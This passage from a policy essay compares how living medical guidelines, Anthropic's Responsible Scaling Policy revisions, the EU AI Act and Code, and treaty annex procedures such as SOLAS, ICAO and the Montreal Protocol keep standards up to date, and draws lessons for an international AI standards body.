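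Systematic reviews collect and assess all the research on a question. Shojania and colleagues (2007) found that 7 per cent of those they examined showed signs of being outdated on publication, and 11 per cent within two years of the literature search, according to *Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews*. One likely cause is the long time reviews take to prepare. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found a median of eight months between the last search and publication, with the longest gap almost four years.

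Fixed timetables have worked poorly. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, recommended updating each one every two years. *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking* found that only 30 per cent of a sample of 501 Cochrane reviews were up to date by that rule. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010 and found that 43 per cent had been updated by June 2017. Of 204 updated reviews that pooled results on a main outcome, only eight had reached a different conclusion, so meeting the two-year deadline would often not have changed the conclusion.

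A trigger directs effort to the texts that need it, but someone still has to fund the monitoring. Johnston and colleagues monitored the evidence for 20 cancer guidelines for a year and found 80 relevant new pieces. Of these, 19 contributed to changes in six guidelines, and the rest supported the existing advice. An AI standards body should expect a similar pattern, with staff spending most of their time confirming that texts are still sound.

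It also helps to revise less at a time. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* uses a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations to raise the question of how many must be wrong before the whole guideline needs an update. The panel for a living guideline hardly needs to settle this, because it can revise one recommendation and leave the other 36 unchanged.

### Living guidelines for COVID-19

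Newly published guidelines can miss recent evidence. In June 2020 a large British trial called RECOVERY showed that steroids helped adults with COVID-19. Some guidelines published that September and October still advised against them, according to *Analysis of COVID-19 Guideline Quality and Change of Recommendations*.

Living guidelines could be much quicker. *Care for adults with COVID-19* explains that Australia's national taskforce could publish an update within days of a major study. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first living guidance on COVID-19 drugs, a recommendation on steroids, on 2 September 2020, about 11 weeks after the RECOVERY team announced its result. WHO then kept adding drugs and changing its advice. *Development of Evidence-Based COVID-19 Management Guidelines for Local Context* describes a team that wrote local guidance from studies up to December 2021,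 then compared it with version 7.1 of the WHO guideline and found significant changes in treatment.

The most detailed evaluation comes from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations*, tracked 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. They counted each revised recommendation as a new one and measured how long each lasted before NICE updated or withdrew it:

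| Recommendations | Number | Median life in days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 739 |
| On drug treatments | 205 | 335 |
| On other treatments | 80 | 775 |
| On diagnosis | 146 | 368 |
| On the organisation of services | 620 | 739 |
| With numerical studies behind them | 60 | 321 |
| With only the committee's consensus behind them | 1,074 | 739 |

Recommendations on drugs lasted less than half as long as those on other treatments, even within the same guidelines. A single revision interval for a whole guideline would therefore have been too long for the drug recommendations or too short for nearly all the others.

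These figures show when NICE acted, which may be later than when the advice became wrong. Many of the medians and upper quartiles fall between 733 and 795 days. This suggests that NICE withdrew or replaced large groups of recommendations at about the same time, and McFarlane and colleagues note that withdrawals were common among recommendations on services. The 335-day figure for drugs is probably a better guide to how quickly new evidence made the advice outdated.

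NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update once its surveillance had shown that one was necessary, and this is the more useful finding for an AI body. The IAEA's minimum for a Safety Guide is 28 months. NICE staff searched for new evidence every week and checked on ongoing trials every month. They also had a written framework for judging triggers, data that other organisations had already collected, and an expert panel already in place that they could convene when needed.

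Keeping a living guideline current takes a lot of people. Germany's guideline for patients hospitalized with COVID-19 relied on an association of 20 university hospitals to collect and assess the evidence on that one disease, according to *Key summary of German national treatment guidance for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*.

### What AI safety has to watch for

Medical panels know roughly which evidence to wait for. *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients* counted 333 publications from the first year of the pandemic on three kinds of COVID-19 treatment. Only a few reported randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. For steroids, there were seven ordinary randomised trials and two larger ones that tested several drugs at once. A panel could wait for these trials and treat most of the other studies as background.

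AI safety has few trials of this kind, and their results quickly become outdated. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn whether its models increase biological risk. The results were ambiguous, and the company notes that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A steroid stays the same during a trial, but many users of an AI model may have switched to its successor by the time researchers finish testing it.

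An AI body would therefore need other triggers, such as leading models scoring near the maximum on a test, a serious incident, or a developer's announcement that a model has crossed a capability threshold. These arrive sooner than trial results but, as with the breach of Hugging Face, provide weaker evidence. The people who maintain an AI standard would have to act on evidence that a medical panel would not accept, and would sometimes have to reverse their decisions.

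### NIST's framework and the EU Code

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) shows how slowly a living document can change. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote this voluntary guide to help organisations manage the risks of AI. NIST calls the framework a living document and promises to review it regularly. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, before GPT-4 came out. In August 2026, 43 months later, version 1.0 was still current and a revision was in progress.

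The only specific changes that NIST describes came from the White House, which told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST may be revising much more. But if revisions to a text aren't firmly tied to new evidence, its owners may leave it alone until someone with political power wants a change.

NIST has also written companion documents, which is quicker than revising the framework. One is a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity that builds on the AI framework and NIST's older cybersecurity framework, according to the National Law Review. Companion documents keep the advice current, but readers have to work out for themselves whether a newer one supersedes part of the main text.

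The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and helps developers meet their duties under the AI Act. Its drafters worked quickly, publishing drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The pace has since slowed. The EU AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so the first review could come as late as mid-2027. The signatories met the AI Office in July 2026 to discuss how to carry out particular measures, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no revision.

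A statement on the Code's safety chapter, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, recommends regular reviews, for example every two years, because they make the rules more predictable for developers. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases, and the AI Office would issue guidance between reviews. Predictability is valuable, but if time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, so much would depend on the quality of that guidance.

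Most of the quick revision happens in the signatories' own safety frameworks rather than in the Code. The Code requires each signatory to write a framework, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. Regulators can therefore keep the Code stable while the details change. The drawback is that the companies subject to the rules write the part that changes fastest.

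### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many other companies based theirs on it, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions on its website, usually with a marked-up copy showing the changes, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a full change log:

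| Version | In force from | Days since the last version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Less prescriptive tests, less often; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold; two levels for AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
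| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More power for an oversight trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | New wording for a weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | New wording for the AI research threshold |

Anthropic treats this policy as a living document, revising it about every four months on average and about every five weeks after version 3.0. It also publishes safety goals alongside the policy, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps each old goal with its original wording and dates. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as outside testers do. It completed the goal on 6 October and moved it to the archive on 19 October with an explanation.

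Some revisions fixed real problems. The first version required testing every three months, and Anthropic found that this led its teams to run tests frequently instead of improving them. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Other changes look more convenient for the company. Version 2.2 narrowed Anthropic's security standard in the same month that the company began applying it. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model. That may be correct, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company changed the standard because it understood the risk better or because it was about to miss the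 requirement.

### How version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026.

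Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its biology tests could neither rule out the risk nor prove it, which made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. Some of the stronger safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of security against theft by states as "currently not possible".

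Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict rule can make the evidence worse if the company that has to obey it also does the measuring.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to report on its models' risks every three to six months, publish a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, and get outside review in some circumstances. It would still delay development if it had a significant lead and could not make a strong argument that the risk was contained. It kept its existing safeguards and moved many stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

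Critics disagreed about how much had changed. The first version had an escape clause for an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily took the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong post replies that the policy had clearly been presented as unconditional. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but prefers an open admission to breaking them silently. Williams and Freund came to see the new version more favorably after an initially negative reaction, though they worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adding the same transparency.

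*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. By then Anthropic had revised the wording of the threshold twice since version 3.0, and the pledge to pause had been gone for more than eight months.

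Even so, Anthropic did slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary steps the company has taken. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay, which is some evidence that the company meant what it said about remaining free to pause. But nobody outside the company could have relied on the delay in advance, and one of the main purposes of a standard is to make conduct predictable.

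### Complying with a text that changes

A company can't comply with a standard that changes while the company is preparing for a review, and a legislature can't sensibly copy a changing standard into law. The IAEA keeps its upper tiers stable partly for this reason. The problem can arise even with voluntary drafts. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that NIST's draft profile could become a benchmark for regulators and for people suing a company, even though NIST was still asking for comments on it.

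Anthropic's own practice supports the objection. Where legal requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy or go further, the company meets them through separate documents, including a compliance framework. It did this partly to keep the policy focused on the most serious risks. The separation also lets Anthropic revise the policy every few weeks without rewriting the documents it shows to regulators.

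Dated versions solve much of the problem. A law can name a particular version, and a review team can agree at the start which version it will use. When the team returns 18 months later, it can grade the host against that version and list separately what the newer one would require. The law still falls behind when the standard changes, but everyone knows what it requires. California and New York instead require developers to publish their own safety frameworks. Such a law does not go out of date each time a framework is revised, but unless it also sets a minimum, a developer can weaken its framework and still comply.

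Notice periods give people time to prepare or object. Anthropic promises in its policy to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so there may be no notice. The company gave customers more notice of a new usage policy, which it announced in early October 2026 and put into effect on 12 November, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. For an international standard, 60 days seems reasonable for most changes, since time horizons that double every four months would grow by about 40 per cent in that time. A body could waive the notice for an urgent new safeguard, but should almost never waive it for a change that removes one.

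The body could also make weakening a standard harder than strengthening it. Anthropic follows the same procedure whether a change to its safety policy adds a safeguard or removes one. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission. An international body could instead let a simple majority add a requirement but demand a two-thirds majority to remove or relax one. A few members under commercial pressure would then struggle to drop an inconvenient rule.

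It can be hard to tell whether a change weakens a rule. Testing every six months instead of every three looks weaker, but Anthropic argues that the change produced better tests. Version 3.4 of its policy required the company to disclose when it removes material from public risk reports, but it also reduced the number of employees certain to see the full text. A body would need to vote on each change separately and treat any relaxation of a duty as a weakening, even if supporters expect it to improve safety.

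Requiring a two-thirds vote to remove a rule could also make members reluctant to add one. This would be a serious problem in AI, where a body has to adopt some tests on little evidence and will get some of them wrong. The body could let new tests expire after a year unless a simple majority renews them. Core duties, such as testing a model before giving anyone significant access to it, should have no expiry date, so that removing them always takes a two-thirds vote.

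## Delegated technical annexes: the record of treaties and of EU law

Changing a treaty is usually slow because, after the vote, enough states must ratify the change at home. Since the 1940s, governments have avoided this delay by putting technical rules in annexes that a committee, a council or a meeting of the parties can amend without new ratification. In the cases below, changes took effect between 39 days and about three years after adoption. Drafting them often took much longer, and the quick procedures worked badly once governments came to see a technical rule as political.

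### Shipping: silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, looks after the convention on the safety of life at sea, known as SOLAS. Governments agreed the first version in 1914, after the Titanic sank. They adopted amendments to the 1960 version six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough formal acceptances to take effect.

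The amendment article of the 1960 convention, which the legal database i-law reproduces, was less strict than this record suggests. Once enough governments had accepted a change, it would have bound all the others except those that declared their refusal beforehand. But it was hard to get enough acceptances, usually two-thirds of the parties under IMO's early conventions. A government that had no objection but never completed the paperwork held up a change as much as one that refused.

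The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. Governments adopted that version in November 1974, but it did not enter into force until May 1980, according to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*. They could not use the quicker procedure until then because the convention itself needed ordinary ratification. The founders of an AI body could avoid this wait by putting the amendment rule in the original agreement.

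South Africa prints the full procedure as a schedule to its shipping law, in acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951):

1. A government proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. All parties to the convention may take part, including any that are not IMO members. Two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the amendment if at least a third of the parties are present.
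3. Governments then have two years to object. The committee can set a different period by a two-thirds vote, but not one shorter than a year.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

The procedure therefore takes at least 18 months from adoption, or two years from when the proposal is circulated. It covers only the convention's technical annex, except the annex's first chapter. Changes to that chapter or to the articles need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

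The voting rules strongly favor change. If only a third of the parties are present, a two-thirds vote could adopt an amendment with the support of as few as 22 per cent of all parties, whereas blocking it by number of states takes objections from more than 33 per cent. The tonnage rule protects the states with the most at stake. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of world tonnage, so they could block an amendment with little help. An AI body that weighted objections by share of frontier development would give the United States, and possibly China, a veto.

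One recent amendment, described in DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 108)*, requires ships to report containers lost at sea. Governments adopted it on 23 May 2024, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026). It took effect on 1 January 2026, just over 19 months later, which is close to the minimum.

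Some changes take longer. The same British document lists 17 resolutions that took effect on 1 January 2026, the oldest from November 2022. IMO probably has changes take effect together because shipbuilders and crews prefer one new set of rules to several. The committee can also set a longer period for objections. Under a 2024 resolution published by the Lithuanian Transport Safety Administration, governments have until 1 July 2027 to object, and the changes take effect in January 2028.

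A government that objects to an amendment isn't bound by it, but other governments no longer have to recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Its ships may then have trouble in foreign ports. A government that needs more time can openly exempt itself for up to a year, which is less risky than objecting because the others must still recognise its certificates.

### Aviation: permission to differ

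The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) keeps most of the world's aviation safety standards in Annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under Article 90 of the convention, ICAO's Council of 36 elected states can adopt or amend an Annex by a two-thirds vote. The change becomes effective within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.

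A state can depart from an ICAO standard much more easily than from a SOLAS rule. Article 38 requires a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, to notify ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, states have 60 days from adoption to give notice. A state may therefore vote for a standard, keep its own rule and still comply with the convention. But the convention applies ICAO's flight rules over the high seas without local variations, and other states need not recognise certificates issued under weaker standards.

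Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014. Twenty months later, in November 2015, the ICAO Council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track large aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. The standard applied from 8 November 2018, which gave airlines three years to arrange equipment, contracts and procedures.

ICAO can change its rules much faster when nobody has to install new equipment. Annex 18, on dangerous goods, requires states to follow a separate set of Technical Instructions, which the Council can change without amending the Annex. On 22 February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because of the fire risk, and the ban took effect 39 days later, on 1 April. This is a more encouraging precedent for AI than aircraft tracking, which took three years. An AI body could withdraw a faulty test with a few weeks' notice,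 but developers would need much longer to rebuild a data centre to a new security standard. The Council called the battery ban an interim measure, yet it was still in place nine years later, so a body that acts quickly also needs to set a date to review its decision.

### The ozone layer: changes that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of substances that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 2(9), the parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a substance already listed, and the change binds every party without ratification. Proposals must circulate six months before the meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It takes effect six months after formal notice, unless the parties choose another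 date. A party that dislikes the result can only comply or leave the treaty.

In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, sooner than planned. For developing countries the end date moved from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. The adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008, just under eight months later.

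Many manufacturers replaced HCFCs with HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists, so the parties had to amend it, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it entered into force 26 months later, in January 2019. The United States did not ratify it until 2022.

| | SOLAS | ICAO Annexes | Montreal Protocol adjustments |
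|---|---|---|---|
| What can change quickly | The technical annex, except its first chapter | Safety standards and recommended practices | Limits on substances already listed |
| Who decides | Two-thirds of the parties voting in the committee | Two-thirds of a 36-state Council | All parties, by consensus or a special two-thirds vote |
| How a state can refuse | Object, or take a temporary exemption | Notify a difference | Leave the treaty |
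| Example | Reporting of lost containers | Aircraft tracking | Faster HCFC phase-out |
| Time from adoption to effect | 19 months | 3 years | 8 months |

The Montreal Protocol separates changes in numbers from changes in scope, and an AI standard can need either kind of update. If an AI agreement with similar rules listed cyberattacks as a covered hazard, its members could tighten the safeguards by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to cover an unlisted hazard. The founders could reduce the need for amendments by describing hazards broadly, though some states would be reluctant to commit to tighter rules on a hazard they could not yet define.

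Article 6 of the Protocol also gives the parties a reason to use their power, because it requires them to assess the control measures at least every four years, with the help of expert panels. Four years would be far too long for AI, but an AI body could also pair a compulsory assessment with a quick vote.

### When the annex becomes political

Tacit acceptance works best when few people outside the industry care about the change. MARPOL, IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, has the same procedure, and its amendments take effect at least 16 months after adoption. This was the normal way to amend both treaties for 50 years, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO. IMO's members then tried to use it for the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for ships' fuel and charge ships for greenhouse gas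 emissions above a limit.

In April 2025, 63 countries, or 80 per cent of those voting, supported the IMO's Net-Zero Framework and 16 opposed it, according to Professional Mariner's *IMO delays adoption of Net-Zero Framework for one year*. Before the October meeting that was to adopt it, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and sanctions. At the meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the framework. BIMCO points out that this would have made the start date uncertain and probably much later, and that the rules might never have taken effect. Because the draft contained fixed dates, a delay might have made some of its requirements retroactive.

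Governments postponed their decision on that proposal for a year, by 57 votes to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping*. In December 2026 they postponed it again, until 2027 (WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026)). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries and notes that most backed the core design. With the 16-month wait, the rules can't take effect before about May 2028.

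The opponents had a reasonable point about the procedure, whatever their motives. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that some delegations argue that any compulsory payment falls outside the part of MARPOL that the framework would amend. IMO's lawyers had advised that the treaty could include such a payment if the parties so decided. But a fund expected to collect very large sums from an entire industry is very different from the usual content of a technical annex, and governments that had accepted the annex procedure decades earlier could hardly have expected it.

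The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial amendments, including a new emission control area in the Northeast Atlantic, because governments had bundled them with the framework. An AI body should adopt each change separately, so that a disputed rule can't delay an urgent correction to a test.

Many technical details in AI are also political. Moving a compute threshold changes which companies have to pay for safety testing, and a cyber test might reveal a government's own methods of attack. An AI body could limit delegation to changes in how to measure compliance with an existing duty, and send anything that adds a duty or a payment back to the members. The drawback is that some thresholds would change slowly, but a body that imposed new duties through an annex might soon lose the procedure altogether.

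### Slow drafting before a quick vote

Tacit acceptance speeds up only the last part of the work. IMO's committees began studying how their rules should apply to autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). They adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, which is voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) lists the next steps: a period of gathering experience, work on a mandatory code from 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030, and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

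If IMO keeps to this plan, binding rules will have taken about 14 years, including the 18 months between adoption and taking effect. Abolishing that final wait would shorten the process by only about a tenth. Some of the other years were useful, since few autonomous ships existed in 2018 and the drafters could use the results of trials. The voluntary code also took effect within six weeks of its adoption, so shipowners can use it in the meantime. Similarly, in May 2026 the committee approved interim guidelines for hydrogen and ammonia as fuels instead of waiting until it knew enough to write permanent rules.

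The IAEA had the same problem with reactor software. In 2009, its guide on the subject was nine years old. *The Development of the New Idea Safety Guide* (Johnson and Duchac, 2017) explains that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had by then written standards on many of the same topics. Both were quickly adding new ones, for example on chips that engineers configure after manufacture. The IAEA would have found it difficult to revise its guide at that pace.

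The agency therefore merged the software guide with a related one on control systems, and limited its software advice to points that were "elemental and basically static". An annex to the new guide lists the IEC and IEEE standards that give more detail on each section. The IAEA could do this partly because the IEC and IEEE already wrote their nuclear standards to fit either the IAEA's requirements or those of the US regulator.

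Even with the detail left out, the IAEA took seven years to produce the guide, which it published in 2016. About 15 experts drafted it, though usually fewer than ten attended a meeting. They sent it to more than 100 specialists in 22 countries and received over 1,100 comments. The advantage of leaving out the detail was that the IEC and IEEE could keep updating their own standards during those seven years and afterwards.

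This arrangement is looser than the delegation in SOLAS, because the IAEA has no vote on what the IEC or IEEE writes. A citation to a particular edition of an outside standard goes out of date, but if a guide cites whatever edition is current, the IAEA endorses text that its committees have never seen. An AI body could cite the current edition but let its staff suspend the citation if a new edition weakened a safeguard.

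An AI body would also have to choose among many outside standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international AI and AI-related standards and describes companies as unsure which to follow. Nuclear regulators could rely on two established engineering bodies, but in frontier AI the developers and a few testing organisations have most of the detailed knowledge, and most of it is not yet in any formal standard.

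### The EU's power to change a threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can update the compute threshold, which becomes outdated as developers get more out of the same computation. It does this through a delegated act, a rule that supplements a law or changes its non-essential parts. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold of 10^25 operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and indicators. Article 52 lets it update the criteria for designating an individual model as posing systemic risk, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

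Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting an act. The act then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. To block the act, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is a set share of states representing a set share of the population. A single state can't opt out. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts, which otherwise lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically.

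This is faster than SOLAS and binds 27 countries, yet the Commission does not appear to have used either power by December 2026. It may not have needed to, since it can designate a dangerous model individually without changing the threshold, including after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can also issue guidelines, as it did in July 2025 to clarify which models count as general-purpose. Less reassuringly, the reason may be that nobody wants to reopen an argument about which companies the law covers. The Act sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether the threshold is still right, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has decided to keep the threshold or failed to consider it.

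### Late standards and a postponed law

The AI Act leaves much of the detail on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. Where no standard exists, a company has to work out for itself what those duties require.

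In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures for the most delayed drafts. A small group would finish the text, and there would be no separate final vote if the first national vote was favorable. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, about three and a half years after the request. Skipping the final vote saves months, but national members lose their last chance to check how the drafters dealt with their comments.

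The main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards were late. The postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices that EU safety law already covers.

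The EU therefore amended the law in just over eight months, much faster than its standards bodies could write the technical detail. Delegation is supposed to make the technical detail faster to write than the law. But the lawmakers had a short text, a fixed deadline and strong pressure from industry, while the experts had to agree on how to measure accuracy, robustness and human oversight in very different products. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late, but its staff would still have to settle the same technical questions. An AI body that makes a duty depend on a future standard gives anyone who dislikes the duty a reason to let the standard run late. It would do better to start the duty on its due date with a simple interim test, then replace that test with the full standard when it is ready.

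In the United States, NIST began a pilot project in 2025 to speed up the early stages of writing AI standards. NIST collects views from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft" and gives it to a standards body as a starting point. Early topics include documentation of AI models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems. ISO, the international standards organisation, estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so it's too soon to know how much time a zero draft saves.

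A zero draft should help most when experts broadly agree and lack only the time to write. If they disagree about what to measure, a polished draft may only expose the disagreement sooner, which is still useful. Whoever writes the first draft also has considerable influence over its scope. Members of an international body might accept a draft from its own staff more readily than one from the government of the country with the most AI developers.

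### Consent

Delegation binds states to rules that their legislatures never approved. The British Foreign Office presented the 17 IMO resolutions to Parliament in June 2026, five months after they took effect. This timing was normal, because the series they appear in records treaty changes already in force, but it shows how small a legislature's role can be.

The usual defence of these procedures is that a state agrees to them when it joins the treaty. This is convincing where the annex has a clear limit and the state can opt out of changes. SOLAS and the ICAO Annexes let states opt out, but the Montreal Protocol does not allow this for adjustments, so its procedure is harder to defend. The parties have accepted it partly because an adjustment can only affect substances already listed, and because developing countries can block one as a group. Developing countries also receive money from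 a dedicated fund to help them comply.

National courts may not accept the reply either. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The judges thought treating such a decision as binding domestic law would raise serious constitutional problems, because it would let an international body make American law. Although the case did not concern an adjustment, a US government that wanted to avoid new AI rules could use a similar argument. An opt-out like the one in SOLAS would make a challenge less likely, but it would also let the most important state avoid any rule it found inconvenient.

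For AI, the opt-out still seems the better choice for most changes. A state with several frontier developers is unlikely to join a body that can bind it against its will, and its membership matters more to the body than perfect uniformity. The body could discourage objections, as SOLAS does, by letting other members decline to recognise safety certificates from a state that has objected.

### The influence of companies

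Moving detail out of a treaty also moves it closer to the people who know most about the subject, many of whom work for the companies the rules affect. Johnson and Duchac considered it vital that the IAEA's drafting team included members of the IEC and IEEE committees, because these members could prevent conflicts between the texts. They also say the guide was based on the assumption that industry was already highly proficient at building control systems and mainly needed advice on the special demands of nuclear safety. That assumption was fair for control systems, which engineers had built for decades, but it would be a poor one for frontier AI, whose developers don't yet know how to show that their most capable models are safe.

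The number of companies also matters. Where many firms compete, some may gain from a stricter rule, as makers of substitutes did when governments restricted ozone-damaging chemicals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of AI models account for over 80 per cent of deployments. With so few providers, a delegated committee could easily depend on experts who share the same interests.

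Trout and colleagues suggest involving insurers, who lose money when a product fails. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address electrical hazards, and it later wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Insurers have good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but may not yet know enough about AI. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported mature controls over autonomous agents. Insurers also have less reason to prevent a disaster too large for any policy to cover.

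A body can reduce its dependence on companies by paying its own testers and requiring committee members to declare their interests. It could also let company experts give evidence and comment on drafts without letting them vote. These measures don't give outsiders access to an unreleased model, so the companies will keep some influence as long as they control what outside experts can see.

### Differences that nobody reports

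ICAO's system depends on states reporting honestly where their rules differ from its standards. When a state reports nothing, a pilot or foreign regulator can't tell whether it complies fully or never compared its rules with the new text. A small aviation authority can easily miss the 60-day reporting deadline, particularly when several Annexes change in the same year.

Tacit acceptance has a similar weakness. IMO tells every government about each formal objection, so open refusals are easy to see, but it lists governments that stay silent and then do nothing alongside those that have trained their inspectors. IMO has no general power to enforce its conventions, and much of the checking happens when inspectors board foreign ships in port.

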